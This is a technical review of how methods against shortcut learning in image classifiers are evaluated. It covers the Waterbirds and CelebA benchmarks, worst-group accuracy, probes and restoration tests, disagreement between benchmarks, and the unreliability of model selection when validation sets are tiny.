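# Evaluating shortcut-mitigation methods for classifiers: robustness and residual shortcut reliance

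## Shortcuts, the two parts of a classifier, and what mitigation can change

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting millions of internal numbers until their answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Training favours any feature that predicts the labels, even one that has nothing to do with the task. Networks have recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and wolves by the snow behind them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes both cases, along with a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the lungs.

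A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in use. A core feature is one that determines the label, such as an animal's shape when the task is to identify the animal. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). They argued that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem, and that psychologists, educators and linguists know similar problems. Other researchers call it spurious correlation, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender complain that the research communities that use these different names mostly cite their own work.

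Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts. The usual test set comes from the same collection as the training pictures, so the copyright tag is there too and still helps the classifier predict the label. Many methods are claimed to rid a classifier of a shortcut, which is hard to check for the same reason. A method may remove the shortcut from the network, leave it there but stop it from influencing the answer, or only hide its effect on the usual test.

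*UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, formalises part of the definition. A label y and an attribute value a form a spurious pair when, in the training data, P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Taken alone, this formula also covers features that are not shortcuts, such as webbed feet, which change the probability of "water bird". Deciding whether a correlation will hold in use requires judgement about the task, because the training data alone cannot show it. *UNMASK* also points out that a trained model may rely on only some of the pairs present, so listing the correlations in the data does not establish which shortcuts the classifier uses.

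### Waterbirds, CelebA and SpuCoDogs

The standard test bed is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assembled from two photograph collections. They cut each bird out of its original picture and pasted it onto a new background of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The label is "water bird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and "land bird" for all others. The background is the attribute, meaning the labelled property that carries the shortcut. In the training set, 95% of each type of bird appears on the matching background.

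A group is all the examples that share one label and one attribute value, so Waterbirds has four. *Discover and Cure* (2023) gives their sizes, with their shares of the 4,795 training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | 3,498 (73%), aligned | 184 (4%), conflicting |
| Water bird | 56 (1%), conflicting | 1,057 (22%), aligned |

A shortcut points to the right label on aligned examples and to a wrong one on conflicting examples. Of the training images with a land background, 98.4% show land birds, and of those with a water background, 85.2% show water birds. A classifier could therefore get 95% of the training images right (4,555 of 4,795) by predicting from the background alone, without learning anything about birds, but it would get all 240 conflicting images wrong. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues spread each type of bird equally over land and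 water because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure.

Some papers also report the counts with land birds and water birds swapped. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both list 3,498 as the count for water birds on water, which would make land birds on water the rarest group. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, name water birds on land as the rarest group.

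Two other data sets, each with two classes, recur in this literature. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from non-blond and the attribute is gender. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. SpuCo's documentation describes SpuCoDogs as the dog part of a larger set drawn from the ImageNet photograph collection. The task is to tell small breeds from big ones, and small dogs mostly appear indoors and big dogs outdoors.

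SpuCoDogs has 10,000 training images in each aligned group and 500 in each conflicting one. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) uses a version of CelebA in which the conflicting groups are 138 blond men and 7,162 non-blond women. The non-blond women are the largest group of all, because blond hair is uncommon among women too. Being a woman raises the chance of the label "blond" from 15% to 24%, which satisfies the formula above, but "non-blond" is still the more likely label for a woman. So a conflicting group is not always rare, and when the shortcut "points to" a label in CelebA, it only makes that label more likely than it would otherwise be.

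### Features and decision layer

Most work on these data sets uses ResNet-50, a network of about fifty layers, usually pretrained on ImageNet. Such a network can be divided into two parts. The encoder is every layer before the last, and it turns an image x into a vector h = φ(x) of numbers called features (2,048 in ResNet-50). The last layer is the decision layer. It computes one score per class, each a weighted sum of the features, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single weighted sum is enough, and its sign determines the prediction.

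A shortcut arises only if the encoder carries information about the background into h and the decision layer gives that information some weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds much of the error comes from the decision layer's weights. Their standard network classified 73.8% of the images in its worst group correctly. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any conflicting examples improved from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned the features of the bird, but the background outweighed them in the decision layer.

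The encoder may not always learn the core feature well. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small two-layer network trained on a task where the true label is positive when exactly one of two inputs is positive, but a simpler shortcut predicts the label on its own. The shortcut competes with the core feature during training and eventually suppresses it. When the correlation is at its maximum, the shortcut always dominates. If the encoder has learned the core feature badly, changing the last layer's weights cannot recover it.

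The point at which a classifier is divided into two parts is also chosen for convenience. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) distinguishes encoding the shortcut from forgetting the core feature, and finds that neither process is confined to a single layer. Earlier blocks of the network mostly help to encode the shortcut, while later blocks mostly lose the core feature. Researchers still commonly divide the network just before the last layer because that layer is a weighted sum, which is simple enough to inspect, replace or test by itself.

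### What each method changes

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples. The loss is a penalty that grows as the score for the right class falls. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the network uses the shortcut to fit the aligned examples with confidence. Their loss then flattens out, which leaves little pressure to use core features, and the network overfits to the few remaining conflicting examples. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, where standard training reached 100% accuracy on the worst group in the training set and 60.0% on the worst group in the test set.

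Balanced retraining restarts from the pretrained weights and trains with all groups equally frequent. Idrissi and colleagues balance the groups either by discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest, which would leave 224 images in Waterbirds, or by sampling the rare groups more often. Either way, the attribute no longer predicts the label in the training data.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. During training it keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest current loss, so it needs a group label on every training image. It also needs regularisation strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, because a network that does so has no loss left to reduce in any group.

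*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) needs group labels only for a small validation set, which is used to choose the settings. It trains a first network for a short time, collects the training images that this network gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those images are repeated many times. The method assumes that shortcuts are faster to learn than core features, and therefore that the first network's mistakes are mostly conflicting examples.

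Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, leaves the encoder unchanged after standard training and fits a new decision layer on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. It assumes that the encoder has learned both kinds of feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* notes that neither this assumption nor JTT's had a theoretical justification.

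Adversarial training changes the features themselves. It trains a second classifier to predict the attribute from the features, while training the encoder to make that prediction fail. The encoder minimises the label loss minus λ times the attribute loss, where λ sets the weight of the attribute loss (notation from Müller and Berens, 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*).

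Dependence-minimising training instead splits the features into a part z₁ for the label and a part z₂ for the attribute, and penalises statistical dependence between them. Müller and Berens try three penalties. Two of them, distance correlation and mutual information, are zero only when z₁ and z₂ are independent. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the overall distributions of z₁ and z₂. It would be close to zero even if z₁ were an exact copy of z₂, so a low value is weak evidence that the two parts are independent.

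The last family comes from machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular examples or classes from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. Lu and Ji adapted four of these techniques to remove a link between label and attribute. The adapted methods aim to make the attribute unpredictable from the features within each class while preserving accuracy on the label. A-NegGrad+ replaces the usual loss on the examples to be forgotten with this objective. A-SCRUB adds a teacher network to preserve the behaviour worth keeping, A-SalUn updates only the weights that matter most to the objective, and A-SSD dampens the weights that matter most to the attribute's direction in the features.

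### Deleted, decoupled or suppressed

If one of these methods gets the classifier to do well on water birds in forests, at least three changes inside the classifier could explain the improvement.

Mitigation may delete the shortcut, so that the features no longer encode the background. A probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict an attribute from frozen features, then predicts the background no better than the label alone would allow. Mitigation may instead decouple the shortcut, so that a probe can still predict the background from the features but the background no longer affects the decision layer's output. Or it may only suppress the shortcut, so that the background is still in the features and still affects the score, but too little to change the answer on the usual test images.

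Lu and Ji sort methods similarly, combining a probe with a test that amplifies what remains of the shortcut in the features. They include a fourth combination, in which the probe finds little but the test brings the shortcut back, and interpret it as a sign that the probe missed something. Suppression is common in the related field of unlearning, where *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most approximate methods leave supposedly forgotten information recoverable in intermediate layers even when the network's outputs indicate success.

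A deleted shortcut should stay gone even if someone later fits a new decision layer to the encoder. A decoupled shortcut is harmless only while the present decision layer stays in place. A suppressed shortcut can return if the pictures change, even when the network stays the same.

Some methods cannot produce every outcome. DFR leaves the encoder unchanged, so it cannot remove information from the features and can at best achieve decoupling. Adversarial training, dependence minimisation and the adapted unlearning methods are designed to do this, but may not succeed. Balanced retraining, GroupDRO and JTT change the whole network but train it only to classify correctly, which it can do under any of the three outcomes.

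### A classifier with two features

A classifier with two features, a core feature c and a shortcut s, illustrates the difference. Each feature is either +1 or −1, and the true label equals c. Aligned examples have s = c, and conflicting examples have s = −c. The decision layer computes a weighted sum of the two features and outputs its sign.

On a conflicting example, the score is 2c − c = c with weights (2, 1) and 2c with weights (2, 0). Both scores have the right sign, and both classifiers are perfect on every group. A probe reads s perfectly in both cases because the features include s. If s is tripled before it enters the decision layer, the first classifier computes 2c − 3c = −c on conflicting examples and gets them all wrong, while the second still computes 2c. The table adds a classifier in which the shortcut dominates and one whose encoder has replaced s with zero. Its figures are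 for data with four groups of equal size.

| State of the shortcut | Features | Weights | Conflicting examples right | Probe accuracy for s | Conflicting right, s tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | (c, s) | (1, 2) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Suppressed | (c, s) | (2, 1) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Decoupled | (c, s) | (2, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted | (c, 0) | (2, 1) | 100% | 50% | 100% |

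The equal groups matter because, if 95% of the examples were aligned, a probe could predict s from c alone with 95% accuracy even after the shortcut had been fully deleted.

The choice to triple s is arbitrary. The weights (2, 1) fail once s grows to more than twice its normal size, whereas (2, 0.1) would work until s had grown twentyfold, so in a real network the difference between suppressed and decoupled is one of degree. The first classifier can also fail when s is unchanged. If the core feature weakens to 0.4 of its usual strength, for example because reeds hide half the bird, the first classifier scores a conflicting example 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 in favour of the right class and gets it wrong, while the second scores it 0.8 and gets it right.

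The example also explains some of the effects of the training methods. The usual loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score in favour of the right class. With 95% aligned examples, the average loss is 0.062 for weights (2, 1) and 0.127 for (2, 0), so standard training favours keeping the shortcut. With equal groups, the losses are 0.181 and 0.127, which favours dropping it. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst group, which is 0.313 for (2, 1) and 0.127 for (2, 0), so it favours dropping the shortcut more strongly. However, multiplying all the weights by ten brings every one of these losses below 0.0001, which leaves almost no training pressure to remove the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues found the same difficulty in networks big enough to memorise their training set.

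Idrissi and colleagues simulated a richer version, with 1,200 noise features alongside the core feature and the shortcut. They scaled up the shortcut to make it quicker to learn. With standard training, the model used the shortcut to fit the aligned examples and the noise to memorise the conflicting ones. When they trained on groups cut to equal size, the model relied on the core feature.

The example carries over fairly well, at least on Waterbirds, to a network with 2,048 features, none of which is simply "the background". Kirichenko and colleagues fed a trained network the bird alone, the background alone and the full picture, and the sum of the first two scores was a good approximation of the third. But their measurement covers only one data set, and the theoretical work on the XOR task found that core and shortcut features interact in ways that a plain sum does not capture. So the example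 is best taken as a guide to what the tests can distinguish.

Measuring accuracy on conflicting groups, the most common test, identifies the dominant shortcut, but the other three classifiers in the table all score perfectly. A probe identifies deletion but cannot distinguish suppressed from decoupled. That requires a restoration test, which alters the features and passes them through the unchanged decision layer to see whether the old behaviour returns. Lu and Ji's Association Restoration Test amplifies the part of each image's features that varies with the attribute within the image's class.

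One can also edit the input instead of the network's internals, for instance by replacing the forest behind a land bird with a lake. In the example, this flips s on an aligned image. The score in favour of the right class then falls from 3 to 1 under weights (2, 1) and stays at 2 under (2, 0). The answer changes in neither case, so an editing test that counts only changed answers would miss the suppressed shortcut, while one that records the scores would detect it.

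## Accuracy on groups where the shortcut misleads

The most common test of a mitigation method needs only the classifier's answers and a group label for each test image. If Acc(y, a) is the share of images with label y and attribute value a that the classifier gets right, worst-group accuracy is the smallest of these shares:

WGA = min over all (y, a) of Acc(y, a)

Papers usually report average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy, and the gap between the two roughly shows how unevenly the errors fall. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), standard training on Waterbirds averages 90.7% but gets 64.9% on its worst group, a gap of 25.8 points. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists an average of 93.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for GroupDRO.

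Lu and Ji add the conflict shortcut rate, which is the share of conflicting examples for which the classifier predicts π(a), the label that usually accompanies the example's attribute value a in the training data. For example, π(water background) is "water bird". With more than two classes, the rate excludes errors unrelated to the shortcut, such as calling a gull on land a penguin. With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so the rate equals the error rate on the two conflicting groups pooled together.

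### Three classifiers with the same worst-group accuracy

Here is an invented test set of 1,000 birds, with each type of bird spread equally over the two backgrounds, and three invented classifiers:

| | Images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land (aligned) | 400 | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Land bird on water (conflicting) | 400 | 90% | 60% | 97% |
| Water bird on land (conflicting) | 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
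| Water bird on water (aligned) | 100 | 96% | 96% | 60% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Average accuracy | | 90.8% | 78.8% | 89.6% |
| Gap | | 30.8 | 18.8 | 29.6 |
| Conflict shortcut rate | | 16% | 40% | 10.4% |

Classifier A misclassifies 40 land birds on water and 40 water birds on land, or 16% of the 500 conflicting images. Classifier B misclassifies 160 and 40, or 40%. Worst-group accuracy does not distinguish them because it measures only the worst group. The background misleads B more often, yet B has a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy because its extra errors bring its average closer to its worst-group accuracy.

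Classifier C does not use the background. It is equally accurate on land and on water, but it is bad at recognising water birds, so its worst-group accuracy is only 60%. Its conflict shortcut rate is above zero because ordinary mistakes on conflicting images also count. Comparing accuracy on the two backgrounds for the same type of bird shows that C does not rely on the shortcut. Moving water birds from water to land lowers accuracy by 36 points for both A and B but does not change it for C. Few papers report all four group accuracies, which this comparison requires.

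With two classes, the worst-group accuracy also limits the conflict shortcut rate. Each conflicting group has an error rate of at most 100% minus the worst-group accuracy, so the conflict shortcut rate cannot exceed that figure either. Of the 27 pairs of scores that Lu and Ji give for their three two-class data sets, one breaks this limit. They list JTT on SpuCoDogs with a worst-group accuracy of 83.0%, which allows a conflict shortcut rate of at most 17.0%, but they report a rate of 31.7%, so at least one of the two reported numbers must be wrong.

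### Removing or reversing the correlation

Average accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the test set. If the three invented classifiers were tested on birds and backgrounds in the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, A would score 96.8%, B 95.7% and C 88.4%. B would beat C by seven points, but C beats B by eleven on the table's test set, where the background does not predict the type of bird.

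A test set can also reverse the correlation, so that most or all of its images are conflicting. A classifier that uses only the background would get 95% right on the Waterbirds training mix, 50% with the correlation removed and 5% with it reversed. *ProME* (2026) runs a controlled test of this kind on ColoredMNIST, where the task is to tell odd digits from even ones and the colour that goes with each answer in training goes with the other answer in the test. With two classes and only conflicting images, accuracy equals 100 minus the conflict shortcut rate, which gives A 84%, B 60% and C 89.6%. A reversed test set alone would not reveal a classifier that had overcorrected and treated a lake as evidence for a land bird, because that classifier would do very well on it. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem through the classifier's errors on the aligned groups.

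Testing a classifier on images from a new source, such as a different hospital, does not necessarily show whether it relies on a shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited the leading data sets for testing robustness to new conditions. On most of them, models that do better on ordinary test data also do better on the shifted data, and standard training often performs best. If the shift made shortcuts misleading, relying on one should raise a model's accuracy on the ordinary data and lower it on the shifted data. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that most of these data sets lack the change in correlation that would expose a shortcut.

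Average accuracy on a shifted test set can hide failures caused by a shortcut. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found subsets of the shifted test sets in widely used benchmarks on which models that were more accurate on ordinary test data tended to be less accurate. Some of these subsets covered more than half of the shifted test set. Measuring accuracy on fixed groups, as in Waterbirds, guards against this averaging, but only for the labeled attribute. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* found that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not capture all the spurious correlations, and *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduced UrbanCars to test for several shortcuts at once.

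### Whether benchmarks agree on the best method

A benchmark pairs a data set with a score for ranking methods. If worst-group accuracy measured how well a method deals with shortcuts in general, benchmarks that use it should rank methods in a similar order. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using published results from SubpopBench, a library with which Yang and colleagues ran 22 mitigation methods on the same benchmarks.

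Methods often ranked differently on different benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, and negatively with scores on NICO++, a collection of images of animals, plants and objects in settings such as grass, rock or dim light. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++. Scores were about equally spread out on these two benchmarks (standard deviations of 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++), so the disagreement is not due to one of them having become too easy to tell methods apart.

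Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is nothing to mitigate. They measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. Different methods must also get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. Finally, the benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones, which they call convergent validity.

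The last requirement needs a definition of "similar", and for that they introduce a statistic K, the task's difficulty due to the spurious correlation:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X and Y are the images and true labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a network after standard training. M_RW is the same network trained with a weight of N/N_g on each image, where N is the size of the training set and N_g is the size of the image's group. In Waterbirds, each image of a water bird on land gets a weight of about 86 and each image of a land bird on land gets 1.4, so all four groups have the same total weight. K compares the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels. If the reweighted network gives the correct label of a single image a probability of 0.8 and the standard network gives it 0.4, K for that image is log 2, or about 0.69. A high K means that discouraging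 the shortcut greatly helps the worst group.

The mutual information between label and attribute is a simpler measure, but it depends only on how often the two occur together. Replacing every background with noise would not change it, even though no network could then use the background. K behaved as it should in most of Bell and colleagues' checks. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the bird, and fell when they added noise to the background. Using GroupDRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values (correlation 0.97), but wrong attribute labels degraded K.

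They then measured whether the agreement between two benchmarks shrinks as the difference in K grows. Their results for six of the eleven benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
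| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. SubpopBench has no attribute labels for it and uses the class labels as groups, and standard training does about equally well on all of them. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions, meets the first two requirements but fails on convergent validity. So does Animals vs. Plants, which is reassuring because Bell and colleagues built it to have a correlation that no network could exploit. Its attribute is the continent where the photograph was taken, which a simple classifier could not predict better than chance.

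The line between passing and failing is partly a matter of judgement. Animals vs. Plants and MetaShift separate the methods barely better than ImageNetBG does, yet they pass that test. MultiNLI's failure is also less certain than it appears in the table, because K depends on the network and the paper warns against comparing values from an image network with values from a language model. NICO++ counts as valid with a K of −0.47, which means that reweighting made predictions for its worst group worse. This largely explains the original disagreement, since NICO++ is hard mostly for reasons other than a shortcut and there is little reason for DFR to help there.

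Checking benchmarks against one another is also weak evidence of validity because the other benchmark may be invalid too, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out. That study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of AI capability and safety and compared families of benchmarks instead of pairs. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a scoring format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Waterbirds and Citybirds tie for the highest convergent validity in the shortcut study, but they share nearly everything, since Bell and colleagues made Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with streets and farmland as the backgrounds.

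### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend computing a new data set's K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this advice by treating eight data sets in turn as the new one. They compared the methods chosen this way with GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with ReSample, which had the best average over the valid benchmarks. ReSample samples rare groups more often.

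By their count, the closest benchmark led to the best choice on five of the eight data sets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie because the procedure also picked ReSample there. The margins on the other four are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.1 points, the largest on Waterbirds, where the closest benchmark was a copy of Waterbirds itself. On MetaShift the procedure did 7.7 points worse than ReSample. Worst-group accuracy averaged over all eight data sets was 71.5% for GroupDRO, 71.8% for the closest benchmark's best method and 72.3% for ReSample. The evidence for matching benchmarks by K is therefore weak, and using ReSample everywhere would have given a slightly higher average. This is consistent with the study's finding that ReSample, GroupDRO, reweighting and CRT, a form of decision-layer retraining, scored high with little variation across benchmarks.

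Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, regardless of its statistical properties, because it treats gender as binary and as something strangers can identify from a photograph.

Even on a single benchmark, scores from different papers are hard to compare. Standard training on Waterbirds has a worst-group accuracy of 11.8% in Lu and Ji, 57.3% in Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' original paper and 74.1% in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). That range is wider than the improvement reported for most methods. Different training budgets explain some of this variation. JTT's published score is 86.7%, with its first network trained for 60 passes over the data. *Peel, Don't Whack* used a single pass because 60 exceeded its training budget, and JTT reached 80.6%. A method's gain over standard training in the same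 paper is therefore more informative than its score.

### Two validation images per rare group

Waterbirds is generous in one respect. According to *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), it comes with 1,199 validation images, which researchers use to choose a method's settings before they touch the test set. Delzer and Bender wanted to know how methods fare when such data are scarce and carry the same bias as the training data, as they often would in medicine. They used five data sets with two classes each:

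- Squares: artificial pictures of a small red square, where the task is to tell bright squares from dark ones and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: portraits with a watermark that is usually bolder on smiling faces.
- CelebA Blond: the hair colour task, with gender as the shortcut.
- Camelyon17: microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
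- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, where size goes with the stage but is not a valid criterion for it.

Follicles has 1,507 images and keeps its natural imbalance. The other datasets come in two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class have the attribute value associated with that class. In the asymmetric version, this is true of only one class, and the other is split evenly between the attribute values. Each rare group has eight training images and two validation images. The test sets are much larger.

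Each experiment started with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, that had undergone standard training from random weights. On symmetric Squares it scored 97.5% on the biased validation set and 51.1% on a balanced test set, with 1.8% on the worst group. Delzer and Bender then tried to repair these networks with five methods, including DFR and GroupDRO. P-ClArC finds the direction in a layer's features that separates images with the shortcut from images without it, and gives every image the same value along that direction. RR-ClArC instead trains the network further with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to that direction.

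The last method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to edit each picture until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then decides whether the edit changed the true class. If it did not, the edit probably changed only the shortcut, and the edited picture joins the training set under its original label. This adds examples to the rare groups.

The table below shows worst-group accuracy on the test sets. Methods that need group labels had correct ones. The bottom row shows average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies, averaged over the data sets. Average group accuracy was also the criterion for choosing most of the study's models.

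| | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
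| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean, worst group | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |
| Mean, average group accuracy | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD scores highest on both means, though its lead over RR-ClArC is much smaller for worst-group accuracy. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy.

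The comparison favours CFKD, though the table does not show this. CFKD's teacher is meant to be a human expert, but the study used a network trained on data without the shortcut, which gave CFKD indirect access to balanced data that the other methods did not have. Bender also introduced CFKD, with other colleagues, in 2023. An expert might do as well as the network on smiles, but the result needs to be replicated with human experts and by researchers who did not invent the method.

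DFR and GroupDRO were also tested under unfavourable conditions. DFR normally fits its new decision layer to images that were not used to train the network. Here it had only 32 images, all from the training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR achieved the best worst-group accuracy of any method. GroupDRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to begin with one that had already memorised most of the rare images. Delzer and Bender acknowledge both problems. Their results are good evidence about repairing a trained network with very little data, but much weaker evidence about how either method performs under the conditions it was designed for.

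### Why so few images make model selection unreliable

Every method has settings, such as the layer at which P-ClArC intervenes, and researchers choose them by the score on the validation set. When a rare group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In the symmetric data sets, where the groups have 98, 2, 2 and 98 validation images, classifying one more rare image correctly raises average group accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a common image.

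Suppose a rare group has only two validation images, and a poor classifier gets 40% of the group right. It will classify both images correctly with probability 0.4² = 16%. If someone tries 20 settings that each yield such a classifier, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score on the group is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. A good classifier that is right 90% of the time will miss at least one of the two images with probability 19%, so the search can easily choose a poor classifier over a good one. Classifiers that start from the same network make similar errors, so the true chance of a perfect score is lower than 97%, but it still rises with the number of settings. With 100 images in the group, the standard error of its accuracy would be at most 5 points, compared with up to 35 for two images.

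Delzer and Bender found that, for P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, the validation score was highest when the method intervened at layer 1, while the test score was highest at layer 6. On Follicles, the P-ClArC setting they selected reached 76.6% average group accuracy on the test set, but another that differed only in how it computed the shortcut's direction would have reached 81.1%. This mismatch affected DFR and GroupDRO less because they have few settings to search. On Squares, where the features are so simple that two images represent a group fairly well, validation and test scores mostly rose and fell together.

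### Group labels given, inferred or missing

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires an attribute label on every test image, and most methods also need attribute labels for training or for choosing their settings. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* and *ProME* both sort their comparisons by how many group labels each method uses, because having more labels gives a method an advantage.

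When there are no labels, one can try to infer them. Delzer and Bender used spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heatmap of the parts of each image that drove the network's decision and groups images with similar heatmaps. A person then inspects the clusters to decide which ones reflect the shortcut. This worked almost perfectly on Squares. On CelebA Blond the clusters followed background colour instead of gender, and on Camelyon17 they followed a black bar that crossed some of the images. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand, but this still failed on four of the nine data sets.

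Where they could infer labels, results were usually worse than with the true labels, but there were exceptions. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there, but GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 40.8% with these labels and 4.8% with the true ones. On symmetric Squares, the inferred labels were nearly identical to the true ones, but switching to them raised RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy from 53.6% to 75.2%. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to the tiny validation sets used for model selection. For the same reason, a difference of ten or even twenty points between two methods on one row of the table above is weak evidence that one is better.

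Kumar infers which examples conflict with the shortcut by disturbing every training image in a fixed way after training and noting which predictions flip. The network classifies aligned images by a shared rule but fits each conflicting image individually, so its predictions on conflicting images change more easily. Rebalancing Waterbirds with the images this method found raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. The method uses no group labels at any stage, which could make it useful where the validation set is too small to help. However, Waterbirds has far more conflicting images than the data sets of Delzer and Bender, so this result does not show whether the method would find eight conflicting images among 800.

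The final evaluation is harder without labels. Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data from its outputs alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on data sets whose groups arise from a strong spurious correlation, although they work reasonably well on subsets without such a correlation.

### What a high score leaves open

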